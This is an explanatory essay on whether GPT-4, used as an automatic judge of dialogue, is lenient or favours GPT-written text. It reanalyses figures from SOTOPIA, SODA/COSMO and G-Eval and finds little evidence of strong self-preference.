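# GPT-4 as a judge of generated dialogue: does it favour text from GPT models over human-written text?

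## How GPT-4 scores a dialogue, and how its scores can be biased

GPT-4 is a large language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. Researchers who build conversational agents soon began to use it as a judge. They give it a conversation, or one reply from a conversation, and ask it to give a score or choose between two candidates. GPT-4 is faster and cheaper than the human annotators who used to do this work, but its scores may not mean the same as theirs. This is a particular concern when GPT-4 or a related model also wrote the text.

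Two early papers on social dialogue, meaning ordinary talk between friends, relatives, buyers and sellers, raised doubts about GPT-4 as a judge. In *SOTOPIA*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) had language models and people role-play social situations. They found that when GPT-4 disagreed with the annotators, it gave a higher score than they did more often than a lower one. In *SODA*, Kim, Hessel and colleagues (2022) published a large collection of conversations written by GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor, and warned that GPT-4 tends to favour GPT-generated text over human writing. Raising every score by the same amount would not change how the texts rank, but raising only the scores of GPT text could reverse the ranking.

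### Why dialogue is hard to score automatically

Older automatic metrics compare a generated text with a human-written reference. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts the short word sequences they share. This works tolerably for translation, where good versions of a sentence resemble each other, but badly for conversation, where a remark has many good answers. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which one speaker suggests seeing a film. The reference reply turns the idea down in favour of something active, while a model's reply accepts and mentions a new film about Turing. Both replies are sensible, but the model's gets a BLEU score of 0.

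The same study compared BLEU with human ratings using the Spearman correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when two sets of scores put the texts in the same order. For replies to Twitter conversations, the correlation between the four-word version of BLEU and the human ratings was 0.34. For technical chats about the Ubuntu operating system, it was 0.12, too small to distinguish from zero. When the researchers randomly split their human raters into two groups, the two groups' ratings had a correlation of about 0.95.

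Nonsense can also score well on word overlap. In *USR*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) answered every dialogue with the same string of the ten most common tokens in a dialogue dataset, including the full stop, "the" and "that". The string scored 3.6 points higher than a trained dialogue model on F-1, a standard measure of shared words.

The alternative is to have a person or a program assess the reply from its context, without a reference. To test automatic methods that do this, Mehri and Eskenazi collected human ratings on Topical-Chat, a dataset of conversations in which each reply should draw on a given fact. They took 60 contexts and gathered six replies to each: four from one small Transformer model under different sampling settings, the reply from the original conversation, and a new reply that a person wrote for the study. Dialogue researchers rated the 360 replies, with three raters for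 each, on qualities such as naturalness and interest. The raters had discussed the instructions beforehand, but the average correlation between two of them was only 0.72 for overall quality and 0.49 for naturalness. We should therefore not expect a judge to reach a correlation of 1 with these ratings, although it may agree with the average of three raters better than one rater agrees with another, because averaging removes some individual quirks.

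### Single scoring and pairwise comparison

In single scoring, the judge receives one text and returns a number. Zhou and colleagues used this method, giving GPT-4 a complete role-played conversation, which they call an episode, and instructions for rating each quality. For goal completion, they told GPT-4 to restate the character's social goals, analyse how far the character had achieved them, write out its reasoning, and then give a whole number from 0 to 10. A program read the number from a labelled field, and the researchers averaged these numbers to score each model. They set the judge's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choices, to 0 to make results more consistent across repeated runs.

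In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two texts and chooses the better one. Kim and colleagues used this method in a revision of their paper made after GPT-4 came out. They told GPT-4 to consider naturalness (listed twice), specificity and consistency, then gave it the dialogue so far and two numbered replies, and asked which was better overall. The prompt ended with the word "Response", so GPT-4 had only to supply the number. In one context they print, a speaker claims to live on fruit, vegetables and chicken, and a friend asks how anyone sticks to that. The human-written reply is that fruit and vegetables are good for you. The reply from COSMO, a model they trained mainly on GPT-3.5's conversations, is to have enough variety to avoid getting sick of the same food. A single verdict on such a pair is weak evidence, so the useful figure is the win rate over many contexts. If GPT-4 picked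 COSMO's reply in 60 of 100 contexts, COSMO's win rate would be 60%.

That prompt did not offer a tie as an option, but the one in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) did. Because the order of the answers can affect the verdict, the researchers also ran every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

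Pairwise comparison requires 45 pairs for ten systems and 190 for twenty, whereas the work of single scoring grows in proportion to the number of systems. But single scores can miss a small difference between two good answers, and Zheng and colleagues expected them to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. To compare the two formats, they converted GPT-4's single scores into wins and losses. On the first turn of their test conversations, these matched its pairwise verdicts in 97% of the cases where both methods named a winner. With ties included, the match fell to 70%, so in most disagreements one method named a winner and the other called a tie.

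### G-Eval, a worked example

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) uses a more elaborate form of single scoring. Its prompt for engagingness, one of the qualities tested on dialogue, first tells the judge that it will receive a conversation, a fact, and one possible next reply, and must rate the reply. The prompt then gives the criterion, in which 1 means dull and generic, 2 means somewhat interesting, and 3 means very interesting or built on an interesting fact. A short list of evaluation steps follows. The language model writes these steps from the task description and the criterion, and the same steps are included in the prompt for every reply. The prompt ends with a form that has a blank for the score.

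One could simply take the number that the model writes in the blank. Liu and colleagues saw two drawbacks. On some tasks one number, such as 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, dominates the ratings. And language models usually answer in whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, so many texts end up tied. G-Eval therefore uses the probability that the model attaches to each possible rating:

score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + p(3) × 3

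and likewise for longer scales. OpenAI did not provide these probabilities for GPT-4 at the time, so the researchers estimated them by asking for the rating 20 times at temperature 1 and counting the answers.

Suppose that, in 20 samples, GPT-4 gives a reply a 1 three times, a 2 nine times and a 3 eight times. The estimated probabilities are 0.15, 0.45 and 0.40, so the score is 0.15 + 0.90 + 1.20 = 2.25. If a second reply gets a 1 six times, a 2 eleven times and a 3 three times, its score is 0.30 + 1.10 + 0.45 = 1.85. The weighted score separates the two replies even though the most frequent rating is 2 for both. When the probabilities are estimated by sampling, the score is the average of the 20 ratings, so it has sampling error. The standard error of the first score is about 0.16, so a gap of 0.1 between two replies could easily be due to chance.

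Most of G-Eval's agreement with human ratings comes from GPT-4 itself, and the probability weighting and evaluation steps add only a little. On a benchmark of news summaries, G-Eval with GPT-4 reached an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 with human ratings. The correlation was 0.502 without the probability weighting, 0.500 without the evaluation steps, and 0.479 when GPT-4 was simply asked for a rating from 1 to 5.

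G-Eval's Spearman correlation with the Topical-Chat ratings, averaged over naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness (the use of the given fact), was 0.588 using GPT-4 and 0.585 using GPT-3.5. The average was 0.259 for BLEU and 0.417 for UniEval, the best of the earlier trained evaluators. (The caption labels these results as Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, but the column headings and the text show that they are Pearson and Spearman correlations.) GPT-4 had higher correlations than GPT-3.5 for naturalness and coherence, but lower ones for engagingness (0.631 against 0.691) and groundedness.

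These numbers are respectable and made a good case for GPT-4 as a judge of dialogue. They don't measure whether it favours GPT text, because Topical-Chat's machine-written replies all came from one small Transformer, not a GPT model. The task was also fairly easy in one respect, since a judge could get much of the ranking right just by telling competent replies from poor ones. On the five-point scale for overall quality, the human-written replies averaged 4.25 and 4.80, while the Transformer's averages were between 2.29 and 2.76.

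### A simple model of the judge's score

It helps to write down what goes into a score:

judge score = true quality + leniency + source preference (only if a GPT model wrote the text) + noise

The judge's score is J = Q + L + S·G + e, where Q is the text's quality and G is 1 for text by a GPT model and 0 for text by a person. Leniency, L, is how far the judge's score exceeds the human score, regardless of who wrote the text. Source preference, S, is the extra credit the judge gives one kind of author when quality is equal. Noise, e, is random variation from text to text. Nobody can observe Q directly, so researchers use the human score instead, which is the average rating annotators gave the same text. That average is also noisy, and annotators may have preferences too.

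In an invented example, five replies have true scores on a scale from 0 to 10, with an average of 5. Three judges score them without random error. The lenient judge adds 2 points to every reply. The compressed judge halves the distance between each reply's true score and the average. The third judge adds 2 points to GPT text and scores all other text exactly.

| Reply | Author | Human score | Lenient judge | Compressed judge | Judge with source preference |
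|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | person | 7 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| B | GPT model | 6 | 8 | 5.5 | 8 |
| C | person | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| D | GPT model | 4 | 6 | 4.5 | 6 |
| E | person | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The lenient judge's scores correlate perfectly with the human scores, even though each is 2 points too high. Correlation measures only whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so adding a constant doesn't change it. A high correlation therefore doesn't show whether a judge is lenient. Leniency can be measured by subtracting the human scores from the judge's scores and averaging the differences.

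The compressed judge also has a correlation of 1, but it scores the best reply too low and the worst too high. These errors cancel out, so its scores are not lenient on average. Compression keeps two systems in the same order but makes the gap between them look half as large, which matters to readers who use the size of the gap.

Source preference does the most harm, and correlation with human scores is a poor way to detect it. The third judge ranks B above A and D above C, each time placing a GPT reply above a better human-written one. The GPT and human-written replies both average 5 in the human scores, but the judge gives the GPT replies an average of 7 and the human-written ones 5. Its Spearman correlation with the human scores is still 0.8, well above the 0.588 that G-Eval reached on Topical-Chat.

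The model also gives a way to separate leniency (L) from source preference (S). The judge's average error is L on human-written text and L + S on GPT text, so the difference between the two errors is S. For example, if a judge scores human-written replies 1 point too high on average and GPT replies 3 points too high, its leniency is 1 point and its source preference is 2 points. A study that contains only GPT text can measure L + S but can't separate L from S.

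Compression can distort this subtraction. Suppose that human-written replies average 6 and GPT replies average 4. The compressed judge from the table would give them 5.5 and 4.5. Its errors are −0.5 on human writing and +0.5 on GPT text, so the subtraction gives a source preference of 1 point even though the judge has none. To measure source preference at equal quality, researchers have to compare texts that received similar human scores or account for the slope of the judge's scale.

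Leniency doesn't affect the verdict in a pairwise comparison, because it raises both texts' scores equally. The verdict depends only on the difference in quality, any source preference (S), and noise. Pairwise comparison therefore removes the effect of a generous judge, but S still has its full effect when GPT-4 compares a GPT reply with a human-written one.

"GPT text" is a loose label, because S may have more than one origin. Self-preference is source preference for text that the judge model itself wrote, as can happen when GPT-4 scores its own replies. Zheng and colleagues call this self-enhancement bias, a term from social psychology. Family preference is source preference for text from related models. It includes any undue credit GPT-4 gives to replies by GPT-3.5, or by a GPT-distilled model such as COSMO, which learned from text that a GPT model wrote. It also includes any undue credit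 in G-Eval's own test, where GPT-4 scored summaries by people and by GPT-3.5. A judge might also favour machine-written text in general. To separate that from family preference, a study needs text from unrelated models as well as from GPT models and people.

### Which GPT-4, and whether it still runs

L and S are specific to a particular judge, and "GPT-4" refers to several, because OpenAI sold access to dated versions, or snapshots. Zhou and colleagues used gpt-4-0613, the June 2023 snapshot. Zheng and colleagues produced their printed examples with gpt-4-0314, from March 2023, and cautioned that later versions might not reproduce them. Liu and colleagues name G-Eval's judge only as "GPT-4", though they too list inconsistent results across model updates among the method's limitations.

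Neither dated snapshot is still generally available. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* list, gpt-4-0314 shut down on March 26, 2026, and gpt-4-0613 was due to follow on October 23, 2026, along with the name "gpt-4", which pointed to it. In November OpenAI no longer listed gpt-4-0613 among its upcoming shutdowns, as expected after that date. Developers cannot use a model through the standard interface after it shuts down, although OpenAI says some may be able to arrange dedicated capacity. The remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 text models are due to shut down on January 14, 2027. Most researchers who want to repeat the SOTOPIA evaluation today will therefore need another judge, and they will have to measure that judge's leniency and source preference.

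## GPT-4 and human annotators on the same conversations: the SOTOPIA data

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 and human annotators score the same conversations. Language models, including GPT-4 itself, played most of the characters, and people played a few. Besides GPT-4's general leniency, the data therefore give some idea of whether it is most lenient towards its own text. The researchers did not report that comparison, but their published averages allow a rough one.

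### Two characters with private goals

An episode starts with a scenario, two characters, and a private goal for each. In one scenario, someone is selling a new Samsung phone for $650. The seller's target price is $610 and the buyer's is $454. Under the instructions, each player gets a bonus for beating their target and a penalty for missing it badly, and neither knows the other's target. The players then take turns, up to a limit of 20. On each turn a player can speak, gesture, do something physical, do nothing, or leave, which ends the episode.

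Every character also has an age, an occupation, a personality, values and a secret. Friends, relatives and romantic partners can see each other's whole profile except the secret, while strangers see none of it. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 draft 40 characters and 90 scenarios, and corrected them by hand. Each scenario had five pairs of characters, which made 450 tasks. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Meta's Llama-2-70b-chat and MosaicML's MPT-30b-chat played the tasks in every pairing.

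After the episode, the judge or annotator rates each character on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Scale | What the rater considers |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | how far the character achieved its private goal |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | whether it behaved naturally and in keeping with its profile |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | whether it learned something new and important |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | whether the conversation helped or hurt the relationship |
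| Finances | −5 to 5 | whether it gained or lost money or goods |
| Secrets | −10 to 0 | whether it revealed something it wanted to hide |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | whether it broke a moral rule or a law |

The scales for secrets and social rules have a maximum of 0 because the researchers treat discretion and good conduct as the baseline. A character that does nothing wrong gets the top score, so a judge that overlooks a breach always scores the character too high.

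### How people rated the episodes

The researchers recruited annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They screened 235 workers by having each rate a sample episode. They rejected those whose ratings correlated poorly with the team's, and two team members read the workers' written reasons. Forty-three workers passed.

The main text reports a sample of 200 episodes, but the appendix reports 222, with 180 between two models and 42 in which a person played at least one character. Two annotators rated each episode without knowing which characters people had played. In every batch, the team checked the quarter of the annotations with the lowest agreement and had an episode rated again if the annotators' reasons did not follow the guidelines.

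To measure agreement, Zhou and colleagues grouped the 11 possible ratings into five equal bins and calculated a kappa score. Kappa is 1 when annotators always choose the same bin and 0 when they agree only as often as random choice would produce. In the version they used, with five bins,

kappa = (P − 0.2) / 0.8

where P is the proportion of cases in which two annotators choose the same bin. The overall kappa of 0.503 therefore means that they chose the same bin about 60% of the time. (The appendix also reports pairwise agreement of 85%, which must rest on a looser definition.) For believability, kappa was only 0.2, so two annotators chose the same bin in about 36% of cases, against 20% by chance. Agreement on relationships was lower still, at 0.161. For secrets it was 0.95, probably because most characters kept theirs and both annotators gave a 0.

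The human score for believability is often the average of ratings from two people who disagreed. This noise weakens any correlation with GPT-4's scores, but it doesn't explain GPT-4's leniency, because random disagreement lowers the human average as often as it raises it.

A difference in the instructions may explain some of it. Zhou and colleagues write that GPT-4 and the annotators received the same instructions, but in the appendix only the annotators' version includes worked examples of good and bad ratings. In these examples, learning about a used car's mileage and maintenance does not deserve a 10 for knowledge, and a free pizza is worth only 1 point for finances. Without this advice, GPT-4 might well give higher scores on both dimensions. This doesn't explain the scores for social rules, where the example of a bad rating is one that was too harsh. An annotator had given −8 to a character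 who took more than a fair share of some possessions.

The researchers also gave GPT-4 a description of each part of every scale, but this did not help. The correlation with human scores stayed about the same for goals, knowledge and relationships, but fell from 0.45 to 0.35 for believability and from 0.33 to −0.59 for social rules.

### GPT-4's errors were mostly upward

More than 74% of GPT-4's scores fell within one standard deviation of the human score. On a 2024 conference poster, Zhou and colleagues shortened this to the stronger claim that GPT-4 "aligns with humans' judgement 74% of the time". The paper does not specify which standard deviation was used. If it was the standard deviation of the differences between the two scores, the figure is unremarkable, because about 68% of any normal distribution lies within one standard deviation of its mean.

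Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4's scores were more often above the human annotators' scores than below them. They based this on a chart of all the differences and did not give the proportion above and below zero. The chart combines the seven dimensions and all kinds of player, so it is evidence that GPT-4 is lenient, but not that it favours text from one source over another.

To find where GPT-4 was most lenient, the researchers took the lowest and highest human ratings of each character as a range and checked whether GPT-4's average fell inside it. For most dimensions, the average was inside the range or close to it. For secrets and social rules, it was often much higher, and the researchers call these scores "overly optimistic". The test is easier to pass for believability, because the annotators' disagreement made the ranges wide.

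The averages understate the problem with social rules. Annotators gave GPT-3.5's characters −0.59 on average, while GPT-4 gave them −0.08, a difference of only half a point on an 11-point scale. Most characters break no rules, so the difference must come mainly from the minority of episodes in which annotators saw a breach and GPT-4 saw a smaller one or none.

Scores for social rules were also uninformative with a recent judge from another company, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. In *SocialGym* (2026), it used SOTOPIA's dimensions to score 4,588 episodes of games between language models, and gave 0 for social rules almost every time. The reason may be different in this case, since according to the paper, deception within a game did not count as a violation.

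### Agreement on models and on people

Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores with human annotators' scores using the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. They calculated it separately for characters played by models and characters played by people.

| Dimension | Agreement between annotators (kappa) | Correlation, model-played characters | Correlation, human-played characters |
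|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0.382 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Finances | 0.714 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | 0.161 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Social rules | 0.746 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Knowledge | 0.368 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Secrets | 0.95 | 0.22 | none |

GPT-4's scores agree most closely with human annotators' scores on goal completion, whether a person or a model played the character. A follow-up paper, *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), reported goal correlations of 0.86 when GPT-4 played the character and 0.76 when a smaller model, Mistral-7B, did.

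The figure for secrets is probably missing because a correlation is undefined when one set of scores doesn't vary. GPT-4's average score for human players' secrets was exactly 0, the top of the scale, so every individual score must have been 0.

The table does not fully support the paper's statement that when humans play the characters, the correlations "drop significantly on all but one dimension", the exception being goals. The correlation for social rules rises from 0.33 to 0.42, and the one for relationships falls by only 0.07. The 42 episodes with people in them contain between 42 and 84 human-played characters, and the sample has roughly 360 to 400 model-played ones. In a rough check that treats the characters as independent, only the drop on finances is statistically significant (Fisher's z test for a difference between two correlations).

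Even that drop may be due to the choice of tasks rather than to the players being human. People played only the 20 tasks the researchers had selected as hardest, while the models played the full range. If outcomes vary less among the hard tasks, correlations will tend to be lower there, whoever is playing. The same caution applies to the 2024 poster's statement that GPT-4 is "significantly worse when evaluating human behaviors".

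Zhou and colleagues toned down their main conclusion. In October 2023, they wrote that GPT-4 could, with some caution, stand in for human judgment of models on "most dimensions". In the March 2024 version, they reported the same correlations but claimed this only for "some dimensions". The later wording is fair, since three of the seven correlations for models in their table are 0.33 or lower.

To find out whether GPT-4 favours GPT text, we need the size of its errors for each author. Correlations don't measure favouritism, as the example of the invented judges in the previous section showed.

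### Subtracting human scores from GPT-4's scores

Zhou and colleagues published two sets of averages for the models, one from GPT-4 as judge and one from the annotators. Subtracting the annotators' averages from GPT-4's gives an estimate of GPT-4's error in judging each model. The paper does not report these differences.

| Dimension | GPT-4's characters | GPT-3.5's characters | Llama-2's characters |
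|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | +0.32 | +1.26 | +1.11 |
| Believability | +1.65 | +2.35 | +3.82 |
| Knowledge | +0.62 | +0.95 | +1.33 |
| Relationship | +0.08 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| Finances | +0.39 | +0.19 | +0.28 |
| Secrets | +0.13 | +0.10 | +0.23 |
| Social rules | +0.29 | +0.51 | +0.56 |
| Mean of the seven | +0.50 | +0.75 | +1.04 |

GPT-4 was most generous to Llama-2, a model from another company. The column for GPT-4's characters has the smallest mean, and the smallest figures for goals, believability, knowledge and social rules. If self-preference were the main cause of the leniency, that column would have the largest numbers.

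Human annotators gave characters played by GPT-4 an average of 7.63 for believability and those played by Llama-2 4.28, a gap of 3.35 points. GPT-4 as judge gave them 9.28 and 8.10, a gap of 1.18. The smaller gap doesn't show that GPT-4 is biased against its own text, because a compressed scale produces the same pattern. GPT-4's scores cluster near the top of the scale, which leaves little room to rate good text higher than the annotators did. Its own characters could have gained at most 2.37 points before reaching 10, while Llama-2's gained 3.82.

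Three averages per dimension aren't enough to separate compression from source preference. Even a straight-line model has four unknowns: the level of the judge's scale, its slope, the extra credit for GPT-4's own text, and the extra credit for text from the related GPT-3.5. Compression could therefore hide a moderate self-preference. But self-preference alone can't explain GPT-4's leniency, since GPT-4 was more lenient towards Llama-2 than towards any GPT model.

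Subtracting these two tables is also problematic because they cover different conversations. The averages GPT-4 gave come from all 450 tasks, including those in which MPT-30b-chat was the partner. The annotators' averages come from the much smaller rated sample and leave MPT out because it performed so poorly. Zhou and colleagues found that a weak partner lowers the other character's scores as well. For instance, when Llama-2 and GPT-4 were supposed to find a mutual friend, Llama-2 kept failing to answer GPT-4's questions, and both failed at the task. Including MPT therefore probably lowered the averages GPT-4 gave, which would make GPT-4 somewhat more lenient than the table suggests. It could also have lowered some models' averages more than others. A proper test would subtract the scores episode by episode.

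### People against GPT-4 on the hard tasks

The human-played episodes allow a more direct comparison between GPT text and human writing. On the 20 hard tasks, Zhou and colleagues collected 20 conversations between two people and 40 between a person and GPT-4. The players did not know whether their partner was a person or a model. GPT-4 and human annotators then rated the conversations.

GPT-4 scored people higher than itself for achieving their goals, even though its own turns averaged 45.5 words and theirs only 16.8. It gave its own characters 4.85, people talking to those characters 5.95, and people talking to other people 6.15. Both differences from 4.85 were statistically significant. The phone sale shows one way people did better. As the buyer, GPT-4 sometimes opened with its target price of $454, so the seller could only bargain upward. A person playing the same buyer opened at $400.

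The annotators gave the three groups average scores of 5.25, 6.53 and 6.05. They agreed that people did better than GPT-4, but in their ratings the difference was significant only for the people who faced GPT-4. The judge's error for each group is GPT-4's average minus the annotators' average, a calculation that again is not in the paper.

| Dimension | GPT-4 facing a person | Person facing GPT-4 | Person facing a person |
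|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | −0.40 | −0.58 | +0.10 |
| Believability | +0.77 | +0.62 | +0.67 |
| Knowledge | +1.27 | +1.40 | +0.65 |
| Relationship | +0.05 | −0.18 | −0.13 |
| Finances | −0.13 | −0.05 | +0.12 |
| Secrets | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.50 |
| Social rules | +0.38 | +0.10 | +0.35 |
| Mean of the seven | +0.28 | +0.19 | +0.32 |

The mean error on GPT-4's characters is 0.09 points higher than on the people who talked with them, but 0.05 points lower than on people who talked to each other. Because the sign of the difference depends on the comparison group, these results are no evidence of a strong preference either way. The goal scores are just as inconsistent. Compared with the annotators' scores, GPT-4's scores reduced its human partners' lead over its characters by 0.18 points but increased the lead of people in all-human conversations by 0.50.

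Believability gives the cleanest estimate because the annotators rated the three groups almost equally (8.48 for GPT-4, 8.53 for its human partners and 8.43 for people in all-human conversations), so compression matters little. As a judge, GPT-4 was 0.15 points more lenient towards its own characters than towards their human partners, and 0.10 points more lenient than towards people in all-human conversations. These differences are very small on an 11-point scale and may not reflect self-preference at all.

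The sample is too small to show whether GPT-4 slightly favours its own text. All 21 of GPT-4's averages on the hard tasks are multiples of 0.05, which is what 20 whole-number scores would give, so each group may contain only 20 characters. That would also fit the annotated sample, which has 42 conversations involving people, not 60. With 20 characters per group, the difference of 0.09 in the seven-dimension mean is about 13 points across 140 scores, so a few unusual conversations could produce or remove it. We could probably detect a judge that routinely gave itself 2 extra points, like the one in the earlier example, but not one that gave itself a quarter of a point.

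### Later tests of the same ratings

A more recent study, *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), deliberately made the comparison by author. In it, GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, rated conversations between simulated users and five chatbots, including GPT-4o itself, two Llama chat models and COSMO. The simulated users grew more emotional and defiant about a moral problem as the conversation went on. Three trained annotators, who did not know which chatbot was which, rated 70 of these dialogues on the same four qualities as GPT-4o, including empathy and ethical guidance.

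The gap between GPT-4o's scores and the human ratings was about as large for its own dialogues as for the other chatbots'. Deng and colleagues conclude there was no evidence of strong self-preference, which agrees with the SOTOPIA figures. They base this on plots of the two sets of scores, with about 14 dialogues for each of the five chatbots (70 in total), so they too could have missed a modest effect.

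Google's Gemini 2.5 also rated the full set of conversations. GPT-4o came first with both judges, and its lead over the runner-up, Llama-2-7b-chat, was 0.52 points when GPT-4o was the judge and 0.51 when Gemini was. If GPT-4o had been adding much to its own scores, its lead should have shrunk under a judge from another company, unless Gemini favoured it just as much.

GPT-4's leniency on believability, however, was worse in longer material. In *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA*, Goel and Zhu (2025) put the same two characters through a chain of 40 episodes, with their earlier conversations as memory. When they read the results, they saw that GPT-4 scored believability too high and missed obvious faults, mostly late in the chain, when the text had become very long. Characters repeated sentences, took on the other character's personality, or referred to an earlier episode as if it were still going on. Goel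 and Zhu suggest that Zhou and colleagues did not notice this because they used short episodes.

As a remedy, they had GPT-4 answer eight yes-or-no questions about such faults, and subtracted 5 points from the believability score for each fault it found. To check its answers, a person examined 50 episodes that GPT-4 had passed and 50 that it had failed on each question. Across the eight questions, GPT-4 had wrongly passed 57 characters out of 400 and wrongly failed 72 out of 400. So in this sample, the specific questions did not produce the mostly upward errors that Zhou and colleagues saw in the ratings. GPT-4 was still lenient on some questions. For example, when it judged that a character had not recited its private goal word for word, it was wrong in 17 cases out of 50.

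Researchers still rely on the original annotator study to justify newer judges. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) uses GPT-4o as its main judge and cites the agreement that Zhou and colleagues found between GPT models and people, especially on goals. But those results are for GPT-4, and GPT-4o may be more or less lenient. As a check, the paper adds Claude and Llama judges, which gave different absolute scores but ranked the two training methods being compared in the same order. The paper acknowledges that nobody had tested the Claude or Llama judge against human annotators on SOTOPIA.

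## The SODA paper's warning and the evidence behind it

The SOTOPIA ratings gave no sign that GPT-4 strongly favours its own characters, though they could have missed a mild preference. In the SODA paper, however, Kim and colleagues warned that GPT-4 favours GPT text over human writing, so its scores for their own model, COSMO, are probably too high. They did not test this themselves but relied on an experiment with news summaries from Liu and colleagues' work on G-Eval. Their own GPT-4 results lean, if anything, slightly the other way.

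### GPT-3.5's conversations and the model trained on them

Everyday conversation is hard to collect, because people seldom record it and private messages are rightly off limits. Kim and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write it instead, at a cost of about two cents per conversation. Conversations written without any context were dull, so the researchers supplied a situation each time, taken from Atomic10x, a large database of social common sense. For example, one entry links moving closer to a goal with having taken the first step. The researchers turned this into two plain sentences about someone called Madeleine. GPT-3.5 expanded them into a very short story in which a coach encourages her, and then wrote the conversation between Madeleine and the coach.

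The researchers started with 2.2 million conversations and removed those with formatting errors, more than two speakers, harmful content or a non-human speaker. They also used GPT-3.5 to check whether each conversation fitted the event it was based on. That left 1,486,896 conversations. The researchers replaced the speakers' names at random, but all the rest of the dialogue is GPT text.

They then trained COSMO on SODA and on ProsocialDialog, a smaller dataset in which crowdworkers and GPT-3 took turns. COSMO is built on T5, an older Google model, and comes in versions with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters.

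Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared 300 SODA dialogues, written by GPT-3.5, with 300 from DailyDialog and 300 from BlendedSkillTalk. Both of these datasets are human-written. DailyDialog comes from websites for learners of English, and BlendedSkillTalk was crowdsourced. The workers preferred SODA overall by a wide margin and found its conversations more natural, though they agreed with each other only modestly (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A judge that usually picks GPT text over these datasets is therefore agreeing with people, and would show source preference only if it picked GPT text more often than they do.

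### The warning and the scores beside it

Kim and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in December 2022, three months before GPT-4 came out. The final version, from October 2023, includes an appendix with GPT-4's verdicts on COSMO's replies. The researchers caution there that GPT-4 "tends to favor GPT-generated texts", even when people prefer the human writing. They conclude that the scores are probably biased towards COSMO and ask readers to give more weight to the human evaluation. They support their claim about GPT-4 only by citing Liu and colleagues.

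Yet the paper contains data that bear on the claim. Human judges and GPT-4 both compared replies from the smaller COSMO with replies from the same opponents. These were two dialogue models that learned largely from Reddit (GODEL and BlenderBot), two chatbots built on Meta's LLaMA (Koala and Vicuna), and the original human-written replies in DailyDialog. The table gives COSMO's share of the wins for overall quality.

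| Source of the test dialogues | COSMO's opponent | Human judges | GPT-4 | GPT-4 minus human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | GODEL | 86% | 93% | +7 |
| DailyDialog | BlenderBot | 72% | 68% | −4 |
| DailyDialog | Koala | 71% | 65% | −6 |
| DailyDialog | Vicuna | 58% | 54% | −4 |
| DailyDialog | human-written reply | 55% | 52% | −3 |
| BlendedSkillTalk | BlenderBot | 64% | 66% | +2 |
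| SODA | BlenderBot | 83% | 85% | +2 |

Leniency cancels out in a pairwise comparison, so if GPT-4 favoured GPT text, COSMO's share should be larger with GPT-4 than with human judges. Against human-written replies, the case the warning describes, its share was 3 points smaller with GPT-4. Across all seven rows, it averaged 69.0% with GPT-4 and 69.9% with people. Kim and colleagues remark that the two sets of results "align closely" just before they warn that GPT-4's are biased.

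Koala and Vicuna make poor test cases because both were trained partly on ChatGPT's output, so a judge that prefers text from GPT-related models might favour either side. In the other five rows, only COSMO was trained on GPT models' output, and the differences average +0.8 points, which is close to zero.

Kim and colleagues give no GPT-4 verdicts on the larger COSMO against ChatGPT, a model more closely related to GPT-4 than COSMO is. Such verdicts would have been useful because human judges split evenly overall when they compared the two models on SODA's dialogues. They found COSMO more natural in 61% of cases and ChatGPT more specific in 70%. If GPT-4 had picked ChatGPT much more than half the time, that would have suggested a preference for closely related models, or at least for specific replies.

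### Sampling error and the order of the replies

The gap of 3 points is too small to mean much. For a share p of n independent verdicts, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

When p is close to a half, the standard error is 5 percentage points for 100 examples and 3.5 for 200. Kim and colleagues describe samples of 100 contexts, but used 200 human-written replies. If GPT-4 judged all 200, the 95% range around its 52% result is about 45% to 59%.

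The human figure is also uncertain. Three people judged each pair, giving 600 votes, but votes on the same pair are not independent. Kim and colleagues report an alpha of 0.5 for these judgments. If we treat this as the correlation between two judges, the 600 votes carry about as much information as 300 independent ones (600 / (1 + 2 × 0.5)), and the standard error is 2.9 points.

Combining the two errors gives a standard error of about 4.5 points for the difference between GPT-4 and people. The 95% range for that difference runs from 12 points against COSMO to 6 points in its favour, or about 8 in its favour if GPT-4 judged only 100 of the pairs. The true range is probably narrower, since GPT-4 and the human judges seem to have seen the same pairs. These results are therefore consistent with a modest preference for COSMO over human writing, but a bias of 10 points or more would be hard to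 reconcile with them.

By the same method, none of the other differences reaches two standard errors. The largest, for GODEL, is about 1.8. It may have a cause other than bias, because careless workers vote almost at random, which pulls the human share towards 50%. GPT-4 could choose COSMO more often than the workers did simply because it judges a weak opponent more consistently.

Even the human preference for COSMO over human writing is less secure than the paper suggests. Kim and colleagues call the preference statistically significant and report z scores above 12.45 for the DailyDialog comparisons. A 55% share would need more than 15,000 independent votes to reach that score, so 12.45 may be a misprint for 2.45, which 600 votes would give. Allowing for three votes per pair lowers z to about 1.7, just short of the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

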